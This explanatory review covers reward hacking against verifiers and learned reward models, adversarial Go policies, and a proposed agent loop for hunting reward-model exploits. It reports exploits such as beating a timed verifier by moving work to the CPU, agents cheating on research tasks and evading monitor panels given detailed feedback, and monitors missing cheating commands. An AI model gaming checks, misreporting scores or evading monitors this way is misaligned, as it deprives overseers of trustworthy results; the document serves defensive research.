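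A loop can run out of exploits without producing a secure verifier, as happened on one of these KernelBench tasks. The hacker learned to give correct results during the correctness check and worthless ones during timing. The fixer made the verifier check every timed run, so the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run, and the loop stopped after the hacker failed three times. Opus 5 later beat the finished verifier, which timed only work done on the GPU, by moving the calculation to the CPU.

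Neither paper trained a policy on the hardened verifiers, so it is unknown how long the repairs would hold during training. Zeng and colleagues leave that training for future work.

### What carries over to a learned reward model

The cycle of attack and repair also applies to reward models, and Adv-RM already uses a version of it by retraining on the failures it finds. The comparison with a single repair supports searching again after each retraining instead of collecting all the failures first and retraining once. Reward models can also be tested in the same way, with stronger attackers than the one in the loop.

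Letting the attacker inspect its target is harder when the target is a reward model. An agent can read a verifier's code and work out what its programmer forgot to check, but it can learn almost nothing from reading a reward model's several billion parameters. Gradients are more useful, but they often lead to text that no policy would write. Access to the preference data might be closer to reading a verifier's code, since an agent could search the data for accidental patterns that the reward model may have learned.

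Separating the policy from the scoring program does little for a scalar reward model, because the policy sends it text and already can't alter the program. The large early gains on Terminal Bench therefore have no equivalent here. The remaining problem is incorrect outputs that pass the checker, and the loop made slower progress against those.

The biggest difference between verifiers and reward models is in how developers repair them. A developer can patch a verifier's clock without changing its correctness check, and can undo the patch or copy it to another task. Retraining a reward model changes parameters that affect every score. Developers can reuse corrective response pairs for another reward model, but they have to train each model on them, and each retraining has its own side effects. Developers can still put ordinary code in front of a reward model. For instance, a line that reduces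 repeated spaces to one would completely remove the preference for triple spaces. An LLM judge's rubric falls in between, because a developer can rewrite one sentence but can't be sure that only the intended judgements will change.

The solver's job is worth copying for reward models, although it becomes larger. For example, a developer who has trained a reward model to penalise confident wrong answers should check that it still favours confident correct ones. A verifier tested on ten honest programs only has to give ten correct verdicts. A reward model tested on ten good responses of different quality has to rank up to 45 pairs correctly, and retraining could reverse any of those rankings.

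Someone also has to know which responses are good. The hacker–fixer experiments relied on a language model to separate cheating from honest passes, but whether a program did its task is usually a matter of fact. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had confirmed an exploit and found no false alarms. Open-ended writing rarely has such a clear answer, and *Weaver* (2025) reports that reward models and LLM judges still fall well short of a perfectly accurate verifier. If the judge that picks the good responses is biased toward confident answers, as the reward model is, the collection will include confident wrong answers, and the check will reject repairs that correctly lower their scores.

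## Whether repairs hold: debiased reward models and retrained Go programs

Retraining a reward model can change every score it gives. A developer who knows which bias to remove can make a much smaller change, because a scalar reward model works in two stages. The transformer turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the hidden state h. The reward head then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results, so the score is w · h, where w is the list of weights. Two methods from 2026 edit only this last stage.

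### Editing a known bias out of a reward model

Fein and colleagues call their method mechanistic reward shaping. To find out how a reward model represents length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the short solutions from that of the long ones. The result, scaled to unit length, is a direction p that points from short to long. The repair subtracts from each hidden state whatever lies along p:

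h_new = h − α(p · h)p

At α = 1, the reward head receives nothing along that direction.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a hidden state has only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and that the reward head weights them by 0.5 and 1. A long wrong answer with hidden state (6, 1) scores 4.0, and a short correct answer with hidden state (1, 3) scores 3.5. Removing the length direction sets the first number to zero, so the scores become 1.0 and 3.0, and the correct answer now scores higher.

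Fein and colleagues built similar directions for hedging and for answer order, and the edits reduced all three biases. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In newer models that penalised long answers, the edit weakened the penalty. After the hedging edit, each model still scored a flat statement higher than a hedged one when it had ranked the right answer first, and scored the hedged one higher when it hadn't.

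The repairs barely reduced ordinary accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before the repairs and 69.3% with all of them combined, a drop of 0.8 points. The statistical test was only for whether the drop was smaller than five points, a lenient margin when about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The method did not work well against flattery. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement and useful information along much the same direction, so an edit can't remove one and keep the other. They put the reward models' preference for particular language models' writing styles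 in the same category.

Even when a direction is suitable, an edit can remove too much of it. Fein and colleagues also measured how well a reward model's preferred level of stated confidence tracked correctness. At α = 1, the edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At α = 1.5, the correlation fell to about zero for both.

HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, changes the reward head's weights instead of the hidden state:

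w_new = w − αPw

Here Pw is the part of w that lies along several unwanted directions. When the reward head is linear, removing it is equivalent to mechanistic reward shaping, since w · (h − Ph) equals (w − Pw) · h. The methods differ in how they find the directions. Fein and colleagues start with a named bias and write examples of it. Liu and colleagues start with pairs of good and hacked responses, keep only those where the reward model preferred the hacked one, and average the difference between their hidden states. They had about 20 training pairs for each failure pattern, and for each reward model they targeted the three or four patterns on which it did worst.

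They compared HARVE with retraining on the same examples mixed with five times as many ordinary preference pairs. These are averages over eight reward models:

| Test | Original | Retrained | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted patterns | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other patterns in RewardHackBench | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Hard section of RM-Bench | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The averages come from the paper's results for each model and imply a gain of 24 points on the targeted patterns, although the paper's text gives 21.1. Either gain is large for so few examples and no retraining. The side effects are small on average but uneven. Three of the eight models got worse on the untargeted patterns, by up to 1.9 points, and one model's accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The RM-Bench gain is weaker evidence than it appears, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench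 results when choosing α for each model.

A developer using either method has to decide in advance which biases to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a separate edit for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence, and chooses among them for each new dataset. The choice depends on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change those scores, so it requires no preference labels. The paper also uses one edited reward model to train policies. Claude Sonnet 5 graded their answers and found less padding and flattery and about the same quality.

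Liu and colleagues didn't train policies with HARVE, but one of their diagnostic tests suggests why such training matters. They split each unwanted direction into a part shared with general style and a part specific to the failure. On average, removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points, removing only the specific part raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. If a reward model mixes its biases together like this, editing one could change how much the others affect its scores.

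### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training policies after a repair and measuring more than the bias they had targeted. Three of them had also worked on mechanistic reward shaping. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a leading Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

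They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four 600-step training runs at each value. At λ = 8, shortening an answer from 204 tokens to 170 adds about 2.7 to its reward.

| Measurement after training | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
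| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length and didn't change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called the repair a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging takes up tokens, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already favour confident answers. The experiment is stronger evidence of the damage than of this explanation. Trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only four points, and a policy that writes less may also lose accuracy because it works out less before answering. A run with the same length penalty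 and a reward model whose preference for confidence had been removed would help separate the two explanations. Mechanistic reward shaping might not cause the same harm, because a fixed penalty is cruder than removing a direction.

They call the general effect reward bias substitution. It requires the remaining biases to be correlated with the one that was removed and to carry some information about quality. Length and flattery appear to meet the first condition. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict they described. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. But flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment. A correlation indicates which biases to watch after a repair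 but doesn't establish that any will grow.

To classify a repair, Lamparth and colleagues compare policies trained before and after it, asking whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether any other bias shifted:

| Quality of the policy's answers | No other bias shifts | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
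| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses can't show which of these has happened, because the outcome also depends on the policy. Suppose a repaired reward model still scores a confident wrong answer 0.2 higher than a hedged correct one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e², or about 7.4. With the same reward model, and therefore the same benchmark score, a starting model that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time ends up giving it 7% of the time, while one that starts at 30% ends up at 76%.

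Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same repair leads to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every measurement on the fixed test data is identical across the four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. As a practical example, they cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

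They also reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, the quality of answers from selection or training fell in at least one setting. Twelve showed an improvement, but a full set of other biases wasn't tracked. For the remaining 13, the effect on a policy's answers wasn't measured.

One of the five was a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it, it cut the average correlation between score and length, pooled across all prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction made all four of the newer reward models favour short answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias. Mechanistic reward shaping was also one of the five, although it improved the selected answers for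 four of the five reward models tested.

Lamparth and colleagues propose running best-of-n sampling or a short training run with the repaired reward model, using at least two unrelated starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Claude Sonnet 5's grades for BiasReducer leave out confidence. Even tracking the full list would not rule out that one bias had been replaced by another that isn't on it.

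### Adversarial policies before language models

None of these experiments repeats the cycle of repair and new attack many times. Researchers have done that with game-playing programs, where the term "adversarial policy" comes from. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied contests between simulated humanoid robots. Earlier attacks had tampered directly with an agent's observations, which a real opponent usually can't do. Gleave and colleagues instead trained an opponent whose ordinary movements would confuse its victim. These adversaries won reliably, though their movements looked random and uncoordinated. Retraining a victim against one adversary protected it from that adversary, but running the attack again produced a new one that beat it.

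The robots were not especially skilled, which might have explained their vulnerability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

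The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. A policy in ordinary training has similarly limited access to its reward model.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

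Training an adversary against the patched program produced a different exploit. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, where a visit is roughly one step of looking ahead before a move. With that much search, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

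The adversary loses to amateurs, but its strategy was simple enough that a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. The attack therefore doesn't depend on an odd input that works on only one board.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as before, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still captured rings but built them slightly differently.

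### New adversaries against three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of making a Go program more robust and trained new adversaries against each. The adversaries' win rates depend heavily on how much the program searches, and about 64 search visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
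|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Continued from all earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
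| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Having KataGo practise on attack positions continued the approach its developer had begun. It led to one new type of exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier board positions. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks on the December version to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then found another ring attack that won more than half of its games against the May version, even when KataGo searched heavily.

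Over the nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an adversary against the latest victim and retraining the victim with 18% of its games against that adversary. Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had practised on. The final victim also beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it remained vulnerable to the last adversary, which had trained throughout the nine rounds, and to another that started from an early version of the original attack.

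The last defence was to change the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to ring attacks.

Apart from the gift attack, nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. They differed in the ring's size and the stones inside it, differences that barely matter to a human player. Amateurs can learn from an explanation to avoid all these variations, while the retrained programs mostly learned to defend against the ones in their training games.

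Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go, because KataGo is far better than any human, its opponents can only make legal moves, and playing well against an adversary doesn't conflict with playing well in general. They say that if defences fail under these conditions, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. Reward models lack all three advantages. They don't judge writing better than people do, a response can be almost any text, and a repair can lower accuracy on ordinary responses. But nobody normally trains a policy to defeat a reward model, and the KL penalty keeps an ordinary policy near its sensible starting point.

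These results describe Go programs from 2024 and earlier. A more recent card-game experiment also suggests that playing strength is a poor guide to robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that two closely matched programs ended up 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Only one such opponent was trained for each program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

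### The dispute over endless patching

This evidence could mean that patching never ends, because an attacker can always find the nearest remaining weakness. Tseng and colleagues think attackers have the advantage over defenders in Go. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each round of repair can move a reward model's bias elsewhere, so the next round has to target it there.

The opposing view is that a reward model only has to resist exploitation until training stops or its developer updates it, because a policy trains for a limited number of steps. Wang and colleagues considered it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest either training on a much larger collection of attacks or updating the program under attack while its attacker is still learning.

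Go provides good evidence for one part of the pessimistic argument, that after a repair, attackers find the nearest remaining weakness. The next successful attack was usually a slightly different ring. The evidence that this would continue forever is weaker, because there were only nine rounds and the repairs did make some attacks harder. The ring attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. The separately trained adversary, after about 1,400 GPU-days of training, won only 4% at that level against the version repaired over nine rounds.

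The adversary that had continued through all nine rounds did much better, winning 42% of games against an opponent using 16 times as much search. It had trained for longer than the earlier adversaries and may also have benefited from what it learned in previous rounds. The same could happen with language models. A policy that continues training after the reward model is repaired keeps any habits that exploited the old reward model, and some of these may be close to a new exploit. Restarting the policy after each repair, which resembles using the separately trained adversary, takes more training but may make the repair last longer.

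There is much less evidence that reward models will need endless patching than there is for Go programs. The length-penalty experiment covers one repair and one side effect, overconfidence, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't correct the overconfidence and then look for a third problem. Adv-RM's two rounds used only one kind of attack.

Adv-RM also provides the best evidence that delay is enough, because its retrained reward model postponed the decline in the policies' quality. To benefit fully, a developer has to stop training before the decline, which requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

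A repair such as the length penalty can also reduce how many steps a model can safely be trained for. Training for 600 steps did no measurable harm to trivia accuracy without the penalty, but lowered it by up to 15 points with the penalty. A developer who kept the stopping point that had worked before the repair would have stopped too late. Checking length would have suggested that training was going well, but checking trivia accuracy and stated confidence during the run would have revealed the problem.

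Making an attack require more compute also helps only if the attack then requires more than is available for training a policy. In the study by Tseng and colleagues, the adversaries with published compute figures used between 5% and 26% of their victims' total training compute. Ordinary policy training may use more than that relative to the reward model's training compute, since training a policy in the Adv-RM experiments took more GPU time than training a reward model. A reward model that was only as hard to exploit as these Go programs would therefore depend on the KL penalty, the policy's sensible starting point and early stopping to prevent exploitation.

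Updating the reward model is more promising than the history of KataGo suggests. Anyone can download a KataGo network and train against the frozen copy for months, and later updates don't interrupt that search. A language-model developer controls both the policy and the reward model, so they can pause training when quality starts to fall, repair the reward model, and restart the policy. The experiments on bias substitution and on Go didn't test this, so it is unknown how many pauses a training run would need.

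How quickly a developer could make these updates depends mostly on how much compute it takes to find new weaknesses. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as retraining the victims. They conclude that the next improvement should be a way to find varied attacks with less compute, so that a defender could train against many more of them.

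## Pointing an autoresearch loop at a reward model

Research agents could supply the cheaper and more varied search that Tseng and colleagues call for. Nobody appears to have published a full autoresearch loop run against a learned reward model or an LLM judge, so the design below is a proposal. Its parts come from experiments on other targets, and it is unknown how well they would work together.

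The nearest published work is an audit of LLM judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which of a judge's known flaws a policy would exploit first. They worked from a fixed list rather than having an agent look for new flaws, but their answer suggests that a search should aim for the flaws a policy would exploit first, which is a better goal than finding as many as possible.

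### Which failures a policy will find

Lyu and colleagues used seven judges, which compared a policy's answers to maths problems with reference answers, and 14 kinds of worthless response, such as gibberish. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind (its propensity) and how often the judge accepted it as correct (the judge's false-positive rate). They multiplied these to get the exposure:

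exposure = responses per training step × propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure estimates how many times per step the judge would reward a given kind of response at the start of training. Suppose the policy writes gibberish in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, while the policy writes empty openings in 3% of responses and the judge accepts them 40% of the time. With 256 responses per step, as Lyu and colleagues used, these invented rates give exposures of 1.2 for gibberish and 3.1 for empty openings, so the policy should learn to exploit empty openings first.

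In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the policy learned to exploit its judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. In these runs, the policy never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. At 256 responses per step, an exposure of 1.92 means that about 0.75% of responses follow the pattern and are accepted by the judge.

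These patterns appeared in only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to write each one at a chosen rate, up to 4% of the fine-tuning examples. Without this step, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiment is good evidence about which available loophole the policy will exploit, but not about how often loopholes become available. Exposure also describes only the starting policy, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one.

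Even so, exposure explains why an odd string matters less than a strategy that a policy can learn. Policies often write confident wrong answers, so a strategy like that has high exposure. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found gibberish that fooled a leading reward model almost every time, but its exposure is practically zero because no ordinary policy writes it.

### What the agent may change

The agent would edit one attack program, which takes a prompt, the target reward model and the starting policy, and returns a few responses. The program could sample from the policy, rewrite the policy's answers, follow gradients or train an adversarial policy. A fixed evaluation harness runs the program on prompts the agent has never had access to, so responses stored from earlier runs are useless.

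| Part of the loop | Agent's access |
|---|---|
| Attack program | Reads and edits |
| Library of methods and results | Reads; the harness adds entries |
| Target reward model | Scores and weights |
| Starting policy | Samples and probabilities |
| Search prompts | Reads |
| Scoring code and gold judge | None, apart from the resulting score |
| Selection prompts, test prompts and held-out reward models | None |

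The library matters because, in the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, Claude mostly recombined ideas from existing methods. For reward models, the library could start with best-of-n sampling, Adv-RM's adversarial policy, REFORM's guided writing, the search for biases by Wang and colleagues, and simple edits such as cutting off a correct answer after its first sentence. Each method should have running code and a record of which reward models it worked on.

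A good library can also narrow the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a survey of earlier methods and asked them to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an LLM judge rated as novel, the winning sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, and it did not perform worse on the benchmark. A defender wants varied attacks, so it would make sense to run some searches with a novelty requirement and others without.

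The harness should limit compute, as Claudini did, but it also needs a separate limit on gold judgements, which are likely to cost the most. It can score every response with the reward model first and send only the high-scoring ones to the judge. A single short time limit would exclude useful methods such as training an adversarial policy, which takes about as long as training an ordinary one. The harness could instead run most programs for minutes and the few most promising ones for a day.

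The loop needs three separate sets of prompts. The agent works on the search prompts, and the developer uses the selection prompts to choose the best program and the test prompts to measure that program once. Chen and colleagues similarly chose among their leading methods with a held-out benchmark, then tested the winner with Petri, an automated audit they had not used to make the choice.

Held-out reward models test whether the program can find failures in a model it wasn't developed on. A failure that exists only in the target still needs repairing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a comparable check when an agent wrote benchmarks meant to be hard for two language models. The best benchmarks were also hard for a third model, whose results the agent never received, which suggests that the agent hadn't just exploited quirks of the first two.

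### Scoring an exploit without a target output

Claudini's harness could check for particular tokens. No fixed output marks success against a reward model, so the harness has to compare two judgements of the same response. With R for the reward and G for the gold reward, it could count response y to prompt x as an exploit only if

R(x, y) > 90th percentile of R for the starting policy's responses to x

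G(x, y) < median of G for the same responses

Training would reinforce such a response even though it is worse than what the policy typically writes. The exact percentiles are adjustable. Bukharin and colleagues required a gold score almost two standard deviations below average, which selects severe failures. A median cutoff also admits milder failures, such as an unjustified tone of certainty, which an ordinary policy is more likely to learn.

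The harness would then group the exploits by strategy and score each strategy by its success rate on unseen prompts multiplied by its propensity. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

| Strategy | Success rate | Propensity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| Padding with restatements | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 |
| Confident wrong answer | 8% | 20% | 0.016 |

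The total is the sum over strategies rather than a count of successful attacks, which would favour gibberish. An agent therefore gains nothing from submitting the same exploit in a hundred wordings.

Propensity is easy to measure if a program can recognise the strategy. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each combination of starting policy and problem set, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a strategy appears in none of 4,000 samples, its true propensity is probably below 0.075%. At 256 responses per step, its exposure is then at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold in their main runs.

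This measure suits patterns that are either present or absent. A policy can become more confident gradually, so no single response marks when it adopted the strategy. A strategy can also start too rare to measure and become common after training has changed the policy in other ways. A low score therefore justifies delaying a repair, but it doesn't prove that the strategy is harmless.

### When most reported exploits are false

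The judge that supplies the gold reward will make mistakes, and an agent could find them without a deliberate attack, just by keeping whatever the judge scores higher. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, catalogues deliberate attacks on such judges, including attacks during training.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when real exploits are rare. Suppose an attack program produces 1,000 high-scoring candidates, of which 20 are real exploits. The judge catches 90% of the real ones, or 18. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49. It reports 67 exploits, of which only 27% are real. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this table:

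| Situation | Real exploits flagged | Others flagged | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 20 real exploits | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Two judges must agree, with independent errors | 16 | 2 | 19 |
| Two judges must agree, with mostly shared errors | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| One judge, after a repair leaves 2 real exploits | 2 | 50 | 52 |

(Rounding explains why 16 and 2 add up to 19.)

Retraining on the 67 reported exploits would be harmful, because 49 of the new preference pairs would teach the reward model to penalise acceptable responses. The number of reported exploits is also a poor measure of progress. In the last row, the repair removed 90% of the real exploits, but the number reported fell by only 22%.

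A second judge helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. The row with shared errors assumes that the second judge repeats 79% of the first one's false alarms. That figure comes from *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different task. A panel of three language models missed cheating in 56 submissions, and a panel of three different models missed it in 44 of those. The comparison is loose because these were missed cheats instead of false alarms, but it is a good reason not to assume that judges from different companies make independent mistakes.

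If the judge's error rates are known, we can estimate the true number of exploits:

real share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 20 exploits in 1,000. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 6%, the same 67 flags would imply only about eight real exploits. The false-positive rate will also tend to rise during the search, as the agent learns which harmless responses the judge wrongly flags.

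So people have to keep checking the judge. Checking 67 responses takes about a day, but 300 experiments with 67 flags each would produce about 20,000. People could instead label a random sample of the flagged responses from each stage of the search and a smaller sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing what the judge decided. They should also check every exploit a developer plans to use in retraining.

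A developer could avoid much of the problem at first by choosing tasks where a program can supply the gold reward, such as maths with known answers. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an attack-training system that runs its scorer as a separate service, so that the scorer can be an LLM judge for one target and a fixed rule or a small classifier for another. The developer would then add the methods developed on maths to the library for open-ended writing, where they would need an LLM judge.

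### Cheating by the search agent

The agent's instructions would be unusual in asking it to fool one scoring model but not another. The agent might also tamper with the evaluation, reuse results as Claudini's agent did, or report work it hadn't done. Three studies from late 2026 help show how much a developer should rely on instructions, monitors and the design of the loop.

Huang and colleagues gave 17 language models 38 research tasks, with instructions that neither invited nor prohibited cheating. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks but only 2.9% of attempts at narrower ones, such as writing fast, correct code for a stated purpose. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. Letting the agent control its own evaluation was especially risky. When Huang and colleagues permitted cheating on one such task, twelve models reported scores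 of about 0.85 for a system that scored 0.46 on an independent test.

The fixed harness should make an attack search more like the narrower tasks, although the agent could still cheat if the gold judge is easy to fool. In a similar task from Huang and colleagues, agents wrote prompts to extract a secret word from another model, and a lenient judge accepted replies that only looked like leaks. The independent check had access to the secret word and used a different victim model. A developer could build a similar check by planting a few biases in a copy of the reward model, as Wang and colleagues did. The developer would then know which exploits of those biases are real, and could measure how many the agent finds and how many it makes up.

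Detailed feedback can also help agents evade detection. In a further experiment, agents had up to five attempts to cheat without being caught by a panel that read only their code and reported score. Across 79 model-task pairs, 40.5% eventually evaded the panel when they received its decision, its reasons and a history of earlier attempts, compared with 20.3% when they received a generic rejection. Huang and colleagues had told these agents to evade detection, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the history. An agent with honest aims would still benefit from knowing why an attack failed. A reasonable compromise is to give it full details of the target reward model's scores, but only an overall success rate from the gold judge.

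A developer may hope that another language model will catch any cheating by reading the agent's record of its work. Li and colleagues tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 records from 13 long machine-learning tasks. People and language models checked which commands involved cheating. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 records, and the researchers had a model insert it in the other 128. A typical record has over a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a cheat.

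| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Precision and recall are measured over individual commands. F1 combines the two for each record, and the table gives averages over all records. Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands on average.

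Recognising that a run is suspect is easier than finding the exact command, and is often enough for a developer to discard the run. But every record in HackBench contains cheating, so these results don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest run. Li and colleagues also mention that agents rarely cheated in preliminary experiments when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The loop's instructions should include such a prohibition, since it is easy to add.

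Forbidding agents to cheat is less reliable when they share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents broke the rule when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated when the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in the record.

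Rejecting a cheat but leaving it in the record gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read them also cheated. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass the test, whereas an agent attacking a reward model can succeed honestly, so cheating would probably be less common in this loop. Even so, the harness should remove cheating methods from the shared library instead of leaving them there with a warning label.

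The loop should also restart the agent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had read an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated.

Giving up the shared library would be too cautious. Chen and colleagues ran five agents at a time on each problem. On sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with a forum for posting results and 17.1% without it, though this compares only one run of each. The critic in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) can also check what enters the library, because it gives its most serious warning after even one success that depended only on how the judge read the case.

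### The hardening cycle

Once people have confirmed a set of exploits, the developer repairs the reward model, searches for new exploits, checks the repaired model's accuracy on ordinary responses, and then trains policies on it.

The repair should begin with the strategies that have the highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair in four runs by automatically rejecting one exploited pattern, and the policy then exploited another. They had predicted which one before training. Predictions based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate alone were right in none. A developer can therefore estimate in advance which known weakness a repair will leave most exposed and repair that one as well, but this method doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody has found.

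The right repair depends on the attack strategy. Ordinary code can handle odd spacing, but fixing a preference for unjustified confidence requires editing the reward model or retraining it on pairs that vary confidence and correctness separately.

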